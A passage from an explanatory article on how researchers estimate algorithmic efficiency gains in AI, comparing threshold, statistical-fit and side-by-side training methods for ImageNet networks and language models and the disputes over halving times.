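The 44-fold gain equals log<sub>2</sub> 44 ≈ 5.46 halvings of the compute needed. June 2012 to May 2019 is 84 months, so the halving time is 84 / 5.46 ≈ 15.4 months. A line fitted to all six records gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the 16 that Hernandez and Brown report. Over the same period, Moore's law (a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years) would have cut the cost of a given amount of compute 11-fold.

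Progress was less regular than a single halving time suggests. None of the tested networks reached AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than GoogLeNet until April 2017, and then the record nearly halved in eleven weeks. Some famous designs never held the record. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 needed less than half of AlexNet's compute, but GoogLeNet, which came earlier, needed even less.

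Part of the gain comes from using a network of the right size for such a modest target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 with a scaling rule from the EfficientNet paper, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 2.1. They also credit batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside a network as it trains), residual connections (which let signals skip layers), sparser layers and automated architecture search. They ran few tests that removed one of these at a time, so how much each contributed is largely guesswork.

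The threshold method also doesn't count the gain from reaching a score for the first time. No earlier system had done what AlexNet did, and an older design might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it, but the method measures only the reductions in compute that came after AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think that such firsts are probably a larger part of progress than the gains they measured. For example, they suggest that scaling up DQN, the early Atari-playing program, to match the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody can check this estimate by the threshold method without paying for the scaled-up DQN run.

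Hernandez and Brown invited other researchers to add records to the list. Entries had to include their calculations, and ImageNet entries could not use outside images or captions. Nobody had changed the list since 1 June 2020 when an index of code repositories last checked it in January 2025, and every gain in it came from Hernandez and Brown's own paper.

### When the figures come from different sources

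Counting a multiply-add as one operation or two makes no difference to the halving time or the gain if every row follows the same convention. Erdil and Besiroglu count it as two in their AlexNet figure, so substituting that figure for Hernandez and Brown's would mix the conventions and change both results.

| Figures used | AlexNet | EfficientNet-b0 | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each multiply-add counted once | 2.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 44-fold | 15.4 months |
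| Each multiply-add counted twice | 5.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 44-fold | 15.4 months |
| AlexNet from Erdil and Besiroglu, EfficientNet-b0 counted once | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 78-fold | 13.4 months |

The error is only two months because the period is long. A factor-of-two mistake in one entry adds or removes exactly one halving, whether the two methods are seven years apart or one. At the 16-month pace, a year brings about a 1.7-fold gain. If the older method's compute is mistakenly doubled, the gain appears to be 3.4-fold and the halving time drops below seven months. If it is mistakenly halved, the newer method appears to need more compute than the older one.

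OpenAI's public list contains an error of this kind. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy, and reported a tenfold efficiency gain with a halving time of 17 months. But the list gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, which is a 23-fold gain. The EfficientNet-b1 figure probably leaves out the backward pass. The model uses about 0.7 billion operations per image and needed 71 epochs, which comes to 0.74 teraflop/s-days for the forward passes alone and 2.2 for all training.

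The list also gives the wrong starting date, putting ResNet-50 in January 2015 when the paper came out that December. It dates all the translation systems to January as well, though none of their papers appeared in that month. With both corrections, the gain is about 7.7-fold over 42 months, and the halving time is 14 months. That is close to the rate at AlexNet's level, so Hernandez and Brown's conclusion that the two rates are similar still holds. The list's uncorrected compute figures and dates give a halving time of less than 12 months.

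### Easy and hard thresholds

Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the chosen score, and were surprised that it didn't. Erdil and Besiroglu think that it does. They give these halving times for different levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the yearly gains follow from the halving times):

| Fixed score | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9-fold |
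| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000-fold |

Progress appears faster when measured at higher scores because older methods are closer to their limits there. Suppose no amount of compute can take an older method above 82% or a newer one above 84%. With one unit of compute, each method scores 16 points below its limit, and every tenfold increase in compute halves that gap.

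| Fixed score | Compute, older method | Compute, newer method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1 | 0.68 | 1.5-fold |
| 80% | 1,000 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 81% | 10,000 | 260 | 38-fold |
| 82% | never reaches it | 1,000 | infinite |

Every row compares the same two methods, so the improvement looks modest or unlimited only because of the choice of score. An easy score has the opposite problem. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an old method can reach it with a little extra compute, so better methods seem to matter less.

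The halving times in their table closely match the predictions of the statistical model they fitted to their tally, so the times probably describe that model rather than a series of real networks. In the model, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet's own images can't exceed about 86% with any amount of compute, so 88% is beyond the older methods' limit and that row is best ignored. From 60% to 80%, where most of the networks scored, the halving time changes by only 13%.

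The table also suggests that the choice of threshold explains little of the gap between the two studies. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate an overall halving time of about nine months, and they suggest that Hernandez and Brown got 16 months partly because they chose an easy target. But at a 60% threshold, close to AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is under eight months. Most of the difference must therefore come from the data and the way the two studies analysed them.

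A sensible threshold is a score that several methods reached in different years and that is well below the best possible score. Reporting the halving time for two or three such scores shows whether the result depends on which one is chosen.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured efficiency gain in language models also depends strongly on the amount of training compute and on the older method used for comparison. It extrapolates that two changes account for 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text. Both changes save more compute at larger scale.

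The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an old invention could save a larger share of compute each year without anybody improving it. A yearly rate measured while budgets grow may therefore overstate what researchers would achieve on flat budgets. Applying a gain measured at one scale to another is also risky. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's level, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call the estimate speculative, and it assumes that a saving measured on small image networks applies to the largest models of 2018.

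### A fixed capability instead of a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation than in vision. The Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier to reach the same quality. But language benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to follow one fixed score for long. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed a level on their combined capability scale, which links many benchmarks. They assume that

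capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* while capability stays fixed, ln *F* has to fall by Δ*b*/*k*. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

To find *k*, they needed models that differ in compute but not in methods. They had enough data for three families from Meta, with four models in each, and the average *k* was 0.168. They used this value to calculate *b* for every model whose compute they knew. Among the models that set capability records, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. They therefore estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 each year, which means it halves in under five months.

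Each family on its own gives a different answer.

| Family used to find *k* | *k* | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A small *k* means extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the rise. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range therefore runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. The sixfold figure is based on the slopes of only 12 models.

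Other ways of analysing the same data don't narrow the range much. Estimating *k* from all the models at once gives only a 2.7-fold gain. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gives a 20-fold gain, but the two rose together, so the regression can't separate their effects well.

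Ho and colleagues also measured the gain directly, as a check. In each 0.3-unit band of the scale, they found the first model, then later models that set new records for low compute, and fitted a line through them. Across the ten bands, the gains ranged from 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

Wide bands can distort the result. With *k* at 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs about a sixth as much compute as one at the top, even with identical methods. If the first model is near the top and a later one is near the bottom, the line shows a false sixfold gain. Extrapolating from a short interval to a full year can distort the result even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244-million-fold.

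### The case for 16- to 60-fold a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tests the direct method more fully. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each fixed score on the index, the analyst kept the models that reached or passed it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so, then fitted a line.

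| Index score | Models on the line | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median reduction is 16-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves about every three months. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale. The analyst chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for scores of 50 and above. This average depends heavily on the row for a score of 45, where the models span less than seven months. Without that row, it falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is the better summary because it hardly depends on any single row.

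Readers raised several objections to the analysis. One argued that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that any model that matched their scores would look remarkably efficient. When the analyst excluded both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted that the two models weren't the main cause.

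The same reader also thought the spread of the results showed that the method was unreliable. With only the most trustworthy compute figures, the gains ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,400-fold a year, depending on the score. The analyst agreed that no single number deserved confidence, but replied that most of the results were well above the threefold rate in an earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That study covered only pretraining, up to 2023. Kaplan notes that a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A rate based on that loss therefore leaves out gains from better reinforcement learning, which benchmark scores do reflect.

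Other complaints concern the scores. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, or the questions may leak into the training data. Either would make the newer models that use less compute look more capable than they are. Artificial Analysis had also only estimated some of the older models' index scores. When the analyst used only models from July 2024 on, most of which had measured scores, the median was about the same.

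In the end the two sides made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and scored about 66 on the index. The analyst predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a 20-fold saving, and the critic predicted 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 13-fold. They still disagreed about how much of such a saving to call algorithmic progress, since some of it may come from tuning to the benchmarks. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

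### Distillation, missing models and wrong compute figures

The sixfold and 16-fold estimates partly measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Ho and colleagues were more interested in the models that set capability records and in how much of their improvement came from better methods. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one, affects the two measures quite differently.

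Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a year later another developer matches it with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by training a small model on its answers, which is called distillation. The compute needed to match the large model fell 100-fold because its answers were available. But a developer who wanted to surpass the large model couldn't do so with a hundredth of the usual compute, since there would be no stronger model to learn from. MIRI therefore includes distilled models, while Ho and colleagues excluded them. Adding them back lowered their estimate only from sixfold to about fivefold. Ho and colleagues warn that developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models they kept may also be distilled.

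Closed models are often missing because nobody has a usable compute figure for them, and the effect depends on when the missing model came out. If it was the first to reach a score, the line for that score starts later and perhaps too high. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute, and including it would have made that line less steep. GPT-3.5 is also missing, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, starts the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, though a score of 5 surely took much less compute than GPT-4 used. If a later model that used especially little compute is missing, the compute needed appears to fall more slowly than it really did.

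Overestimated compute can also push the rate either way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Leading developers' models are usually the starting points in a catch-up measurement, and overestimating the starting model's compute raises the measured rate. If the first model to reach a score used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but is recorded as using four times that, and an open model matches it two years later with 10<sup>24</sup>, the measured gain is 40-fold instead of 10-fold, or 6.3-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold.

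In the equation of Ho and colleagues, overstating the compute of the newest record-setting model makes progress look slower. A fourfold overstatement lowers that model's *b* by 0.168 × ln 4 ≈ 0.23, which is more than nine months of progress at their rate. If the trend covers two years and the compute figure for the first model is right, a true sixfold yearly gain would look about threefold.

Underestimates of compute distort a catch-up measurement the most because it tends to select the models they affect, as a frontier does. Early versions of MIRI's analysis had the compute needed for a fixed score falling at rates such as 200-fold a year, largely because the database listed the wrong compute for two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

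Even correct figures for training compute leave out the cost of running the model. The analyst compared two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model. The newer one came out only seven and a half months later and did better with an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about seven times as much text to answer the index's questions, and by the analyst's estimate it cost more to run. Some of the compute that seemed to be saved in training was instead used to run the model.

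These differences matter for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year, and warns that these thresholds would have to keep falling too. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years at the slower rate, and in less than 14 months at the faster one. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as IT之家 reports. This would offset about two years of progress at the slower rate and less than seven months at the faster one.

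## Fitting a statistical model to the whole tally

The threshold method uses only the rows that set a record for low compute. Hernandez and Brown's halving time for ImageNet is based on six networks, and some of MIRI's yearly gains are based on two models. A statistical model can use every row that has a score, a date and a compute figure, including the many that never set a record. It doesn't need a fixed score, so results at 65% and 88% accuracy can contribute to the same estimate. It can also treat training data separately from compute.

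The tradeoff is that the analyst has to assume more. The analyst must choose an equation for how scores depend on compute, data and date, and assume that it holds for every design in the tally. The equations used so far also rest on a more troublesome assumption, that all methods from the same year are equally good, apart from differences unrelated to how much compute each team used.

### The ImageNet model

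Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model of this kind to ImageNet results in 2022. They extended a tally by Thompson and colleagues, and the paper's count of 124 models could refer to the tally before or after the additions. They assume that a network's top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C* stands for effective compute and *D* for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the paper's estimates filled in,

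*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 *t* + 0.154 ln(compute / 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>)

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 *t* + 0.063 ln(images / 1.28 million),

where *t* is the number of years since 2012. The two divisors are AlexNet's compute and its number of training images, so for AlexNet everything except the constants drops out. Its predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, close to the 63% in the tally.

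The two factors multiply, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Unlimited compute would raise the first factor to 1 but leave the second unchanged.

The terms with *t* stand for better methods. The model contains no information about the methods, only publication dates, so these terms capture everything other than more compute and more images that raised accuracy from year to year, including better tuning and cleaner labels. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that measured inputs don't explain.

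Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed in advance that the slopes were probably close to zero, which keeps the fit from producing extreme values unless the results support them. Without this assumption, about 5% of their resampled tallies gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

### From the estimates to a halving time

Halving a network's compute lowers *C* by 0.154 × ln 2 ≈ 0.107. Better methods raise *C* by 0.159 a year, so they make up for the loss in

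*H* = ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

The paper reports a mean of 8.95 months instead. Erdil and Besiroglu repeatedly drew new tallies at random from the original rows, refitted the model to each one and averaged the halving times. The average is higher because calculating the halving time involves dividing by the yearly effect. If that effect were 50% smaller, the halving time would rise by 8 months, to 16, but if it were 50% larger, the halving time would fall by less than 3 months. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which means a gain of between 1.4-fold and 10-fold a year.

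The paper also reports that effective compute expanded by about 101% a year. This is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so the yearly gain is e<sup>1.01</sup>, or about 2.7-fold, not a doubling. The matching figure for data is 38%, with an interval from −47% to 134%, so the tally doesn't show whether newer methods needed fewer images.

### Dividing a gain between methods, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu used the fitted model to explain the differences between pairs of networks. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large Vision Transformer, they attributed 43.7% of the improvement to methods, 44.4% to compute and 11.9% to data.

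Dividing a gain among the changes that produced it needs a rule, because the effect of each change depends on which others have already happened. For example, better methods help a network with little compute much more than one with plenty. Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, solve this by averaging each change's effect over every possible order (six orders for three changes).

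The table applies the fitted equation to them, treating ViT-H/14 as a 2020 network with, in round figures, 10,000 times AlexNet's compute and 300 million training images. Each cell gives the percentage points that a change adds to predicted accuracy when made at that point in the order.

| Order of the changes | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, compute, data | 17.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
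| Methods, data, compute | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Compute, methods, data | 7.2 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| Compute, data, methods | 7.0 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Data, methods, compute | 18.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Data, compute, methods | 7.0 | 17.9 | 2.7 |
| Average | 12.4 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Share of the total gain | 45% | 44% | 11% |

The result is close to the published split, but it is an average. Methods account for 25% to 65% of the gain, depending on the order. The 44% share also doesn't mean that the field would have lost 44% of the gain without better methods. The equation predicts 81% for a network with ViT-H/14's compute and images but the methods of 2012, only 7 points below its prediction for ViT-H/14 itself.

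The paper's table of these splits gives the wrong error reduction from AlexNet to ResNet-50. It lists 23.7 points for that step and 10.4 for the step from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, a later network, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The two steps should add up to the total, so the first figure should be about 13.8. The published shares for AlexNet and ResNet-50 seem right, since the fitted equation reproduces them.

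Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the fit is fragile. The software searches for the values that make the published results most probable, and with this tally it can settle on any of several very different sets of values that fit almost equally well. The usual formulas for standard errors are unreliable in such a case, so they resampled the tally instead. Depending on the exact equation, 2% to 5% of the resampled tallies led to one of the other solutions.

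They also assumed that methods improve at a constant pace. A separate term for each year would have let the pace vary, but most networks in the tally are recent, so the estimates for the early years would have been mostly noise. Because they assumed a constant pace, their result is not evidence that the pace was constant.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applies the same approach to text. The score is a model's average loss per token when predicting a text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e<sup>loss</sup>. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

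Ho and colleagues collected results on three tests: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. They took more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Only about 231 rows had everything the analysis required, and a limit of three models per paper removed roughly 50 more. Their main equation is

loss = (*A* / *N*<sup>α</sup>) e<sup>−*at*</sup> + (*B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>) e<sup>−*bt*</sup>,

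where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training set and *t* the time in years. The first part shrinks as models grow and the second as the training text grows. Better methods shrink both.

A year of progress is worth as much as multiplying the parameters by e<sup>*a*/α</sup> and the tokens by e<sup>*b*/β</sup>. Since compute is about 6*ND*, the two rates add up. With the published estimates,

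*a*/α + *b*/β = −0.001/0.083 + 0.038/0.030 ≈ 1.25,

and the halving time is ln 2 / 1.25 ≈ 0.55 years, or between 6 and 7 months. The paper reports a median of 6.1 months from resampling.

In this fit, all the progress comes from needing less text and none from needing fewer parameters. That split is unreliable. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that with small changes to the fitting procedure, most of the progress sometimes came from needing fewer parameters instead, but that the combined rate was more stable.

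To choose the main equation from about 90 variants, Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted each variant to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing one. The variant they chose has separate constants *A* and *B* for each test but the same exponents and yearly rates for all three. Another variant predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each test. Some variants let the exponents change over time, so that new methods help more at some scales than at others. These did about as well as the chosen one, and the researchers could not tell from the tally which was right.

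The estimate moved between the first version of the paper and the one presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024.

| | Ho and colleagues, first version | Ho and colleagues, conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, chosen variant | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, several variants together | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

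Both abstracts round the result to 8 months. The conference paper labels its wider interval 95% in one place and 90% in two others. The wider intervals are the better guide because they allow for the chosen equation being wrong. A halving time of 7.5 months corresponds to a threefold gain per year, and the ends of the interval correspond to gains of about 1.4-fold and more than 100-fold.

Small decisions about how to handle the rows also changed the estimate. In the first version, Ho and colleagues tried measuring training data by the total number of tokens a model had read, including repeats, instead of by the size of the training set. About 90 rows didn't give the number of passes through the data. When they dropped those rows, the median halving time fell to 3.5 months, and when they assumed a single pass instead, it rose to 9.1 months.

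Test conditions are another source of error. A year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, while switching from whole words to parts of words lowered one older network's perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues doubt that such changes explain the trend, because the changes would have had to add up year after year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that no comparison in their tally showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They still attributed 60–95% of the improvement over the period to larger models and more data, because spending on compute grew even faster.

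### When compute and date rise together

Compute and date rise together in the language-model tally, as they did in the linked benchmark scores, so their effects are hard to separate. If every developer used ten times as much compute each year and scores rose by 10 points a year, all three explanations in the table would fit the results perfectly.

| Points from tenfold compute | Points from a year of better methods | Implied efficiency gain per year |
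|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 5 | 5 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 8 | 10,000-fold |

In the last row, a year of better methods has the same effect as four tenfold increases in compute, hence the 10,000-fold gain. More results that follow the same trend would not help separate the effect of methods from that of compute. That requires exceptions, such as a small model from a late year or an unusually large one from an early year.

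Real tallies contain such exceptions, but they aren't random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. This can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the effect of methods to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they are already ahead, the estimated effect of data is close to zero and the estimate of progress is too high.

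Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' tally, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

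One comparison suggests that the real bias made progress look too fast. In controlled experiments that change only the amount of data, the exponent β is about 0.37. The first version of the language-model study put it at about 0.04. The yearly rate of progress from data is *b*/β, so using 0.04 instead of 0.37 makes that rate about nine times too large. If the whole estimate were off by that factor, correcting it would change a halving time of 8 months to 6 years.

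Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the gap between the exponents has other possible causes. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and in much of that range the curve from the controlled experiments has a slope similar to that of their own curve. An equation fitted to noisy results from that range could miss the right exponent even without any selection by developers.

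### Training old and new methods side by side

An experimenter can remove the correlation between date and compute by training an old method and a new one with the same amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from an MIT team that includes Hans Gundlach, does this for language models. It begins with ablations on a small Transformer, in which the team changed one part at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

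Most of the individual gains were below twofold, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, predicts a total of 21.7-fold, but the complete modern network needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Allowing further factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

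The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Each family's loss has a floor of about 1.9, below which no model can go on that text. Above the floor, the losses followed

LSTM: 39.7 × compute<sup>−0.067</sup>

Transformer: 86.2 × compute<sup>−0.093</sup>.

Each doubling of compute removes 4.5% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 6.2% of the Transformer's. This small difference compounds with every doubling. The next table shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer, calculated from the two formulas.

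| Compute used by the Transformer | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 15-fold |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | about 90-fold |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | about 540-fold |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | about 3,200-fold |

A Transformer with most of its post-2017 improvements removed had nearly the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so those improvements save about the same share of compute at every size. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saves a larger share as compute budgets grow, and in an equation with a date term, those growing savings look like steady new discoveries.

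*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. If capability instead equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T* and *T* is fixed at 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the influence of methods whose benefit depends on scale as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

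The choice of the older method matters just as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over dense Transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against dense Transformers is zero. A halving time is therefore hard to interpret unless the older method is named.

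### The 6.5-fold gap

At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the team's reconstruction gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger, and the team can't explain the difference. They suggest it could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions they didn't test, or an error in the exponents.

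The last of these could explain the gap on its own. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25% in either direction and the curves are still made to match the loss measured at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total lies anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, a range that includes 22,000. The total also differs between versions of the paper. The ICML abstract gives 6,930-fold, which would cut the gap to about 3.2-fold.

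The periods also don't match. The 22,000-fold gain covers 2014 to 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats it as covering 2012 to 2023 and spreads its own total over eleven years to get 2.1-fold a year. Over eleven years, a halving time of 8 months gives about 93,000-fold, which widens the gap to 28-fold. Both totals can reasonably start in 2014, because the LSTM in the comparison was available in both 2012 and 2014. The gap then stays at 6.5-fold, and the experimental rate rises to about 2.5-fold a year.

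### Separating data from model design

The date term in a fitted equation also includes improvements in the training text, which neither tally recorded. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures those improvements separately. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each vintage between 2019 and 2025, then trained models that paired recipes with collections. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a loss measured on one collection would have favoured models trained on similar text.

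With a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings clearly overlap, as they did in the ablations.

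A rate of 1.57-fold a year is about half of the threefold rate from the language-model tally. Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate may be too low. Some improvements help only in larger models or with longer texts, their tests left out better tokenisers and synthetic data, and another choice of recipe for each year would have changed the result. Filtering the text may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

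### The case for the earlier estimates

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of the measured progress. The original paper had already warned that its extrapolation ignored this possibility. Ho and colleagues couldn't test it in their later study linking many benchmarks either, because too few of the study's starting models covered a wide range of compute.

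Ho's main objection to the experiments is that they were too small. The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and an early version of the analysis extended the curves to 10<sup>23</sup>. A method's advantage might grow with scale over some ranges but not others, so a pattern among tiny networks may not continue over several more orders of magnitude. The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the Transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that risk.

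The two results are also closer than their totals make them appear. A 3,360-fold gain implies a halving time of 9.2 months if it took nine years, or 11.3 months if it took eleven. Both are well within the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months that Ho and colleagues reported. The experiments therefore don't refute the halving time as a description of what happened while compute budgets were growing, but they do cast doubt on its use for a developer with a small, fixed budget. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring.

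The best evidence that methods improve even when compute doesn't grow comes from models trained with equal compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match that score, and finds that compute efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year. Growth in compute can't explain this gain, but better data could, including text written by stronger models. Both models are also large enough to benefit from inventions that would do little for a small one.

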